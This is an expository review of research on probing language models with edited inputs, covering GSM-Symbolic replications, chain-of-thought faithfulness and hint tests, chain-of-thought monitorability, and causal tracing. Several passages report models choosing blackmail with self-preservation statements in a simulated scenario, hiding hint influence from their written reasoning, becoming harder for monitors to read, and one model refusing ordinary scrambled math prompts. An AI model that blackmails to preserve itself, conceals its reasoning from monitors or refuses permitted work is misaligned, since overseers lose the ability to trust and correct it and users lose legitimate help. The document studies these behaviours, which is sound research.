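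They refitted this regression 2,000 times for each language model, each time on a random selection of the templates, to see how much the estimate depended on which problems they had used. From this they calculated a p-value, which is roughly the probability of an effect at least this large if rewriting made no difference. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop:

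| Model | Originals (%) | New versions (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for larger numbers | p after allowing for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
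| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

Even eight may be too many, because 20 tests at the 0.05 level should produce about one false alarm if there are no real effects. Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, and only phi-2 passed. The correction requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20 and relaxes the requirement step by step for the rest.

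But the other 12 models may well have got worse too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not statistically significant, although Mathstral's 6.9-point drop was. With only 100 originals, the test can easily miss drops of this size. Of the 20 scores, 19 went down. Many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same 100 originals, so the 19 drops are not independent evidence, but a small general drop still seems more likely than none.

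The rerun also suggests a probable error in the original results. For five pairs of models, *GSM-Symbolic* reports the same average score on the new versions, to the decimal, for the base model and its instruction-tuned version. One of these models, Gemma-7b, appeared to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the rerun it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions. Another, Llama3-8b, was the only model that had appeared to improve significantly, but in the rerun it did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the disagreements come from different versions of the models and small differences in prompts, but for these two models a better explanation would be that scores were copied from one row of the table to another. If so, two of the four significant results in the ICLR Blogposts analysis were due to errors in the table.

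#### Larger numbers

The new versions also contain larger numbers. One original problem asks how many of 62 toys are bouncy balls if the rest are 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings. The ICLR Blogposts critique pointed out that the template for this problem uses a total between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original. The critique estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the model's drop in the 2024 study, although the estimate covers only one template.

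Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. But Długosz and colleagues extracted every whole number from both sets of problems and found a clear upward shift. The two distributions differ by up to 12 percentage points (p < 0.001).

They then scored the size of each problem's numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in it. The original toy problem scores log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1. A version with 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys scores about 7.4. Adding this score to the regression made the drop non-significant in four of the eight models (last column of the table). In Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved much closer to 1, so larger numbers probably explain a good part of the drop. In gemma-2b, the odds ratio hardly moved, and the drop lost significance mostly because the estimate became less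 certain.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue reasonably that these failures are not arithmetical. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b's written answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution contains four equations, this difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but in their results it fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues cite evidence that larger numbers can also make a model set up the calculation wrongly. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 made both an arithmetic error and a setup error on the 238-toy problem. It added the three known quantities and got 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from the result to get −80, and stated in its answer that the problem contained an error.

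#### The models whose drop survived

To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues tested the eight models with four new prompts. Two prompts reworded the solved examples, one simply and one under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a Python function, so that a computer would do the arithmetic.

They concluded that the models fail for different reasons. The evidence is clearest for phi-2, whose drop remained with both reworded prompts but vanished with both code prompts, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral showed a drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. For these two, the researchers were left with imitation of learned patterns, the explanation *GSM-Symbolic* had offered for models in general. They acknowledge, though, that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same results.

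With the reworded prompts, Llama-3-8B scored only 21% and 16% even on the original problems, and it often returned nothing. Długosz and colleagues compare the model, which had to follow a format while solving a problem, to a person failing at two tasks at once.

For gemma-2b, the researchers suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because its drop in score disappeared when the examples listed the quantities under headings. This explanation is less convincing, since most of the gap closed because the model got worse at the originals. Compared with the simple rewording, the headings raised its score on the new versions from 10.9% to 14.5% but lowered its score on the originals from 21% to 12%. The researchers describe all these explanations as hypotheses that would need experiments inside the models, such as activation patching, to confirm.

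### Testing an edit to a single prompt

The tests so far measure whether a model does worse over many problems. An auditor may instead want to know whether one edit changes a chatbot's response to one prompt. Comparing one answer from before the edit with one from after it shows very little, because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run even when the prompt stays the same.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose distribution-based perturbation analysis in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*.

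1. Collect *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* answers to the edited one.
2. Turn each answer into a vector using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every pair made up of one original and one edited answer.
3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The result is the effect size.
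4. Shuffle all 2*k* answers into two random groups, calculate the effect size again, and repeat this many times. The results form the null distribution, which shows the effect sizes to expect when the edit does nothing.

The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an effect at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffles matched or exceeded the real effect, p would be 5/1,000 = 0.005. The shuffles themselves provide the null comparison.

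In one experiment, they asked models a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. Telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian had a highly significant effect size of 0.32, while telling it to act as a doctor had an effect size of 0.22, which was not significant. Random variation alone can produce an effect of 0.22, which might have looked moderate without the null distribution.

The experiment covered nine models and eight roles, for a total of 72 tests. At the 0.05 level, three or four of these would be false alarms if no role had any effect. The published table marks 18 as significant without correcting for this. Most of the 18 are probably real, but it is impossible to tell which. For testing many edits, Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 72 tests, the threshold is about 0.0007. Since p can't be smaller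 than 1/(1 + number of shuffles), a test needs at least 1,439 shuffles to reach that threshold.

The method can only detect differences that its similarity measure picks up. Rauba and colleagues found that the p-values and effect sizes depended on the choice of embedding model. Changing the formula in step 3 altered the effect sizes but had less influence on which effects were significant. An embedding model may well treat "Oliver has 185 kiwis" and "Oliver has 190 kiwis" as almost the same sentence, so marking answers right or wrong is better for mathematics.

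A significant change isn't necessarily bad, either. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues changed patient details that should not affect medical advice, such as the name, and details that should, such as the cholesterol level. A good model's advice changes only with the second kind. Phi-3 did best when they allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%.

### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since *GSM-Symbolic*, and grade-school problems are now too easy to tell the best ones apart. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. It scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, for instance by reversing the order of the words, writing the letters in a zigzag across several lines, or alternating the words of two different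 problems. For nearly all of these, the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling.

On average, accuracy fell by only 3% in GPT-5.4 and 8% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell much more in smaller models with public weights, by 47% in Qwen3-30B and 53% in Nemotron-7B, and some of these models scored zero on certain kinds of scrambling. But the test measures decoding as well as mathematics, because a model must decode the text before it can solve the problem. Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from the decoding.

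Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its accuracy fell by 52%, about as much as that of the small models. Golikov and colleagues looked at its outputs and found that it had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as a jailbreak. This is plausible because people do hide harmful requests in encoded text.

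The length limit may also have contributed. Golikov and colleagues ran Claude at its maximum reasoning effort, stopped every answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as failures. Their chart doesn't distinguish refusals from other failed answers. Counting refusals separately and raising the limit would show how much each matters, and scrambling harmless non-mathematical text would show whether scrambling alone triggers refusals. If refusals do explain the result, the 52% is almost no evidence of Claude's mathematical ability, though the failures would still matter to someone who needed an answer.

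To remove the effect of decoding, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five models with public weights did worse on the last problem than when given it alone. In the models whose attention they measured, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems. They conclude that earlier reasoning distracts the model. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that long prompts of this kind hurt performance, but the attention figures are only a correlation. A direct test would be to block attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovers.

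### Do the edits preserve the meaning?

The drop from irrelevant clauses was the largest in *GSM-Symbolic* and the only one that was clearly significant in every model. This finding depends on the clauses really being irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested that assumption with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses in the same style. Accuracy on the 945 usable questions fell by almost as much as in the original 2024 paper.

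GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the 945 clauses was truly irrelevant and approved only 117. In one rejected clause, a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would affect a question about the player's points. An approved clause offers a discount for buying 50 or more items, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. On the 117 approved questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

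This is strong evidence that many clauses of this kind are ambiguous, and that models often respond sensibly to them. A teacher who mentions that five kiwis were small might want them left out. But the result doesn't show that models are never misled. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on 117 questions is about 2 points, so the test could miss a small drop. The choice of judge is a bigger problem. Clauses that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant are probably easy for other strong models too, so the filter may have removed the difficult cases along with the ambiguous ones. A second judge model approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed, although the drop in accuracy was close to zero with either.

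Some of the original errors are also hard to excuse. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Asking people to solve the questions with and without the extra clause would be a better check than asking another model, because if people also subtract the small kiwis, the clause has changed the question.

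A template made from an unclear problem can repeat the ambiguity across many versions. In one version from *GSM-Symbolic*, Liam hires a car from 3 PM to 9 PM with one hour free. The first paid hour costs $13, "and each hour after that is twice the cost". The total is $117 if each later hour costs $26, and $403 if the price doubles every hour. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, but a question like this can pass both checks. An unclear template doesn't necessarily lower accuracy relative to the original problem, which is equally unclear, but it makes the model look less consistent than it is.

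Swapping names is much safer than changing numbers or adding clauses. Reversible scrambling is safe in another sense, since Golikov and colleagues used a program to confirm that they could recover every original problem exactly. The scrambled problem has the same meaning but is harder to read, so a lower score doesn't show that the model reasons less well.

### Following a wrong answer into the network

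Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used very light edits and then looked inside the models for the cause of the errors. They changed the characters' names in 341 GSM8K problems and the format of the numbers in another 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and counted how often a correct answer became wrong:

| Model | All edits | Names | Number format | Errors reversed by patching |
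|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong, so they can be much larger than the drop in accuracy. If 30% of answers went from right to wrong and 28% went from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 2 points. The rate for Mistral's number formats is surprisingly high. It implies that the model solved at least 63% of those originals, whereas the versions released before and after it scored 36% and 52% on the originals in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues. The different problems and prompts may explain the gap, but an error in selecting the problems or reading the answers could also have inflated the rate.

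Han and colleagues took 60 errors from each model and patched in activations from the original problem, one layer at a time, at the positions where the original and altered texts differed. This reversed most of the errors in Llama and almost none in Mistral or Qwen. They concluded that Llama's errors are "localized", Mistral's "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled".

The failure to rescue any of the 60 answers may instead come from an error in the patching. Overwriting the changed words in the earliest layers nearly undoes the edit, so it should rescue at least some answers in any model. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can alter the number of tokens and shift everything after it, so the patch may have put activations in the wrong places. Repeating the analysis on the name changes alone, using names with equal numbers of tokens, would show whether the difference between the models is real.

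Han and colleagues also tried to repair the models. Their most successful method was steering, which here meant adding the average difference between the activations on original and edited problems. It corrected 12.2% of the errors in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Even in Llama, this was far below the 72% of errors that patching had reversed. They take the ranking of the models as support for their three categories, since the errors they called localized, those in Llama, were the easiest to fix. But each category contains only one model, so any other difference between Llama and the rest would explain the ranking equally well.

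Another of their results suggests that the model was nearly undecided on many of these problems. Setting the output of a single MLP layer to zero corrected 29 of the 60 errors in Qwen, where patching had corrected none. A layer whose removal corrects an answer may have been causing the error. But if the model was nearly undecided between two answers, almost any disturbance could have changed its answer back, even one at a layer that had nothing to do with the edit. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could remove the same layers on problems that the model got wrong both before and after the edit. If about half of those answers also became correct, the layers would have no special connection to the edit.

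## Editing a model's written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, anyone can look for the source of an error in the text, whereas Han and colleagues had to look inside the network. This text is called a chain of thought. Writing one improves accuracy on many kinds of problem, and developers now train reasoning models to write long chains before they answer. Developers also monitor the chains for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a coding task.

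Reading a chain of thought as an explanation assumes that it is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation behind the answer. It may not be faithful even though the model writes it before the answer, because the question alone may determine the answer, in which case the reasoning has no effect on it.

Some researchers test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by editing it and checking whether the answer changes. Others add a hint to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

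### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the chains of a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains per question, with an average length of four sentences, and tried four kinds of edit:

- Truncation: cut the chain off after some number of sentences, or remove it entirely, and ask for the answer.
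- Planted mistake: have another model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, then let the chatbot continue from there.
- Paraphrase: have another model reword the beginning of the chain, then let the chatbot continue.
- Filler: replace the whole chain with a row of dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the population with at least four. It correctly calculated 7.2%. When a mistake planted in its reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. The closest choice to 6% was 7.2%. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer, even though the mistake had changed the result of the calculation.

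For truncation and planted mistakes, Lanham and colleagues computed a score for each set of questions. The score is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over all the places where they cut or corrupted the chain. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

| Questions | Truncation score | Planted mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
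|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The written reasoning had a large influence on the algebra answers and almost none on the easy science answers. It changed many of the logic answers but raised accuracy by only a percentage point, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag.

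Replacing the chain of thought with dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against the model storing useful information in its exact wording.

### Why an answer can survive an edit

When a model's answer stays the same after its reasoning is edited, Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already inevitable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites newer evidence of post-hoc reasoning from Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after their answer has stopped changing. But an answer can also stay the same after an edit for other reasons.

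A high score is impossible on easy questions. If a model gets 96% of ARC Easy right both with and without reasoning, it must be right both times on at least 92% of the questions, so its answers can differ on at most 8%. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) mentions earlier work in which scores of this kind mostly tracked accuracy. The same problem affects a well-known finding about model size. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully. Their result shows that the larger model's answers depended less on its reasoning, but doesn't establish whether that reasoning described its computation less accurately. They acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

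The model may also have detected the mistake and corrected it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of their reasoning models had solved. They altered each chain at one of five points, for example by inserting a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model continue eight times. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer for nearly all the problems. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" were central to the recovery. Noise or misleading text could more than triple the length of the chain.

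A model that writes hundreds of words to repair a mistake has clearly not ignored the text, but comparing only final answers would make it look as if it had. Reading the continuation, or just measuring its length, would distinguish repairing the mistake from ignoring the text.

Some planted mistakes are not mistakes, so the model has nothing to correct. Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have contained one. Von Recum and colleagues print an example of an incorrect step that is in fact correct. The problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. The supposedly wrong step describes the new number as 500 plus the original, and as 12 less than nine times the original. That gives 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64, which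 is the right answer. One bad example doesn't overturn a result based on many kinds of edit, but reaching the right answer after a true step shouldn't count as recovering from an error.

### Text the model did not write

If an edit changes the answer, the text influences the answer. Measuring how much is harder, because the model did not write the edited sentence. A standard transformer has no separate record of who wrote the earlier tokens, so it computes the same activations from the same text whoever wrote it. But an inserted sentence may be off-distribution, like a review with words deleted, and the model's response to it may then be poor evidence of how it usually reasons.

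*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of inserting sentences into models' chains of thought in a simulated scenario where models often resort to blackmail. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers also had each model generate many possible next sentences at the same point, and inserted one with the intended meaning. These sentences had a much larger effect and in some cases eliminated the blackmail entirely.

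In the text immediately around the insertion, the model's plan shifted about as often after handwritten sentences (65%) as after generated ones (67%). This suggests that handwritten sentences have an effect at first, but the model later undoes it. The generated sentences may also have made better arguments, since they could refer to details of the situation. Either way, an experiment that uses only handwritten edits can seriously underestimate the influence of a chain of thought.

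When researchers delete a sentence from the chain of thought, the model may write the same idea again two sentences later, so Macar and colleagues regenerated the chain until the idea no longer appeared. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to the final decision. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that writing these statements doesn't drive it. The prompt that led the model to write about its survival remains, and it could influence the decision even without them.

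Paraphrasing results have also become harder to interpret since 2023. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy in reasoning models, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that a model hides messages in its wording, since the model may just have lost a "wait" that would have prompted it to check a step.

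### Hints and the disclosure rate

The hint test changes the prompt and leaves the model's written reasoning unedited. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023 by adding features that pointed to a particular answer. Models shifted towards that answer but gave other reasons in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

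Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Five of the hints were pieces of text that named a randomly chosen wrong answer. One attributed it to a Stanford professor, for example, and another told the model that it had given this answer in an earlier conversation. The measure is the disclosure rate, which Young calls the faithfulness rate:

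disclosure rate = number of switched answers whose chain acknowledges the hint / number of answers that switched to the hinted option

Across all models and the five text hints, there were 29,880 hinted runs. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, and in 7,161 of those the chain acknowledged the hint. Scaled down to 100 questions:

1. The model gives the hinted answer, having given a different one without the hint, on about 34 questions. The other 66 drop out of the calculation.
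2. The chain acknowledges the hint in about 24 of the 34.
3. The disclosure rate is 24/34, or about 70%. The hint apparently influenced the other 10 answers without any acknowledgement.

The disclosure rate alone can't show how often a hint changes a model's answer without the model acknowledging it. If one model switches its answer on 4 questions and acknowledges the hint once, while another switches on 40 and acknowledges it 20 times, the second has the higher disclosure rate (50% versus 25%) but also more unacknowledged switches (20 versus 3). Anyone choosing between the two would also need to know the switching rate.

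Some switches also happen by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer on 9 questions out of 100 when it is run again without a hint. With three other options to choose from, it would switch to the "hinted" one about 3 times, and its chain would have no influence to acknowledge. If this were true of the models in Young's study, 3 of the 10 silent switches would be due to chance. The null comparison is to run every question twice without the hint and count the switches to the option the hint would have suggested. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

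#### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The largest uncertainty in Young's figures comes from deciding whether a chain acknowledges the hint. Young classified every switched answer in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched the chains for telling phrases, such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged the chains that had none.

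| Cases | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Disclosure rate, phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.7 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Professor hint | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Earlier conversation hint | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |

Qwen3.5-27B has the highest rate of all 12 models by one method but the seventh highest by the other, and the professor hint drops from the most disclosed of the five hints to the second least. A chain of thought can contain a mention of the professor, work on the question and a claim to have reached the same answer independently. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. Both are reasonable to measure, but only disclosure by the stricter standard would let a reader know that the hint changed the answer.

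This makes it risky to compare disclosure rates between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's stricter judge and 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. The gap is therefore not evidence that reasoning models have become more likely to disclose hints.

Young also searched for keywords in the chains and in the final answers, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this gap as evidence that models recognise the hint and then "systematically suppress" it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a short multiple-choice answer leaves out nearly everything. Asking the models to justify their choice in the final answer would be a fairer test of suppression.

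### Influence without a mention

When a model switches to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, there are two possible explanations, even if the switch is measured perfectly. The hint may have acted on the answer directly, bypassing the written reasoning, or it may have steered the reasoning that led to the answer. In the second case, the written reasoning is incomplete, but it still helped produce the answer.

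Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. They gave hints to three small models, collected the chains that did not mention the hints, and replaced those chains with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So a substantial minority of the chains that failed the hint test passed this test of influence on the answer.

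They then separated the two routes by mixing questions and chains. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, and let the "hinted chain" be the one that the model wrote when it saw the hint:

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, ordinary chain) − *p*(question without hint, ordinary chain)

indirect effect = *p*(question without hint, hinted chain) − *p*(question without hint, ordinary chain)

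In a hypothetical example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted chain, 0.25 with only the hint, and 0.50 with only the hinted chain. The hint's direct effect is 0.15, and its indirect effect, through the text, is 0.40. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three models on every set of questions. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

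But an indirect effect can be trivial. Chains often end with an answer, and a model that reads "so the answer is B" will tend to choose B regardless of the reasoning before it. Macar and colleagues avoided most of this problem by transplanting only the beginning of a chain. They took 40 questions on which a professor hint worked and picked a chain for each that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the chain's first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The word "wait" was also 30% less common in chains written with a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

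Macar and colleagues describe this as nudged reasoning. Their account is convincing, but some of the gradual rise comes from how they chose the chains. As the model receives more of any chain that ends at B, more of its continuations will probably end at B too. Chains that reached the same wrong answers without a hint would be a good control. If they showed an equally steady rise, the original curves would provide little evidence about the effect of hints.

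Zaman and Srivastava also argue that chains leave out hints partly for lack of space, because some mention appears if a model gets enough attempts. For Gemma-3-4b, the probability that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But if each chain independently had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A person who relies on an answer normally sees one chain, which in this example would omit the hint nine times out of ten. More attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava consider this evidence against random disclosure, but a very low rate of random disclosure would produce the same result.

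Their automated judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint really did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. To check whether these errors affected the conclusions, they repeated the tests of influence on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions held.

Whether such a chain counts as faithful depends on the definition. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to influence the answer through the chain. A chain that passes on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint could meet that requirement and still fail a test of disclosure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that the existing measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable.

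A harder problem is that nobody has an independent record of the model's real reasoning to compare the scores with, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. One solution is to construct cases where the right verdict is known in advance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) and found that perturbation-based measures distinguished faithful chains from unfaithful ones less well than chance. Constructed cases may differ from ordinary ones, but if a measure fails on them, researchers need a strong reason to trust it elsewhere.

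### Reasoning that models leave out

Developers often want to know whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain, even if the chain is incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, calls this monitorability. In some of its tests, OpenAI adds a hint or makes another controlled change, and the monitor, a second model, reads the chain and judges whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must work out which steps the model took or whether it tried to cheat. The monitor scores well by catching real cases without raising false alarms.

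Averaged over these tests, GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains, which often leave out the evidence the monitor needs and are sometimes empty. Among longer chains of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared, except in two tests. In those, the controlled change shifted Astra's answers while the chain contained a rationale that looked independent of the change, much as in the original hint experiments.

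In one of the two tests, which used health questions, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did. A disclosure rate based only on the chains of thought would not have shown this improvement. However, Astra was still generally less monitorable than Sol when the monitor could read everything.

Anthropic's models show a related pattern. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, testers gave Claude Mythos Preview a task in which an attempt to compromise research was already under way. When the model continued the attempt, its outputs were much more likely than earlier models' outputs to be unfaithful to its reasoning. In such cases, a monitor that reads the reasoning has an advantage over one that reads only the output, provided the reasoning is readable. Anthropic's *System Card* for the later Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's reasoning text as somewhat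 denser and harder to interpret, with more jargon.

OpenAI also found that Astra, with its reasoning switched off, could complete many more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require an immediate number, so the model can't work through the problem in its answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

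These results show what Astra can do without a chain of thought, but they don't measure how often it does hidden work when it can write one. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that is right, then when Astra completes a task it can do only with reasoning, some of the necessary working should appear in the chain. Researchers could identify such tasks by running each one with reasoning on and off, then give more weight to the chains from tasks that Astra fails with reasoning off. Outsiders can't currently do this because OpenAI has no plans to release the setting that turns Astra's reasoning off.

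## Finding where a model stores a fact

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", it writes no reasoning that researchers could read or edit. The prompt doesn't mention Paris, so the fact must come from the model's weights. If researchers knew which weights store a fact, they might be able to correct an error without retraining the whole model.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to find where GPT models recall facts, and concluded that recall happens in the MLP layers in the middle of the network. They then built a method for rewriting single facts in those layers. The method works well, but later experiments showed that it also works in layers where patching had found little sign of the fact.

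### Causal tracing

Their procedure, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. For the corrupted run, it keeps the same prompt and adds noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name instead of switching to another landmark.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer, and records the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before they enter the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
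3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites the residual stream at one token and one layer with its clean value.

Repeating step 3 for every token and layer gives a map of two quantities:

total effect = probability of "Paris" in the clean run − its probability in the corrupted run

indirect effect of a state = probability of "Paris" with that state restored − its probability in the corrupted run

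Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single best state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example), recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the answer has to be there by then.

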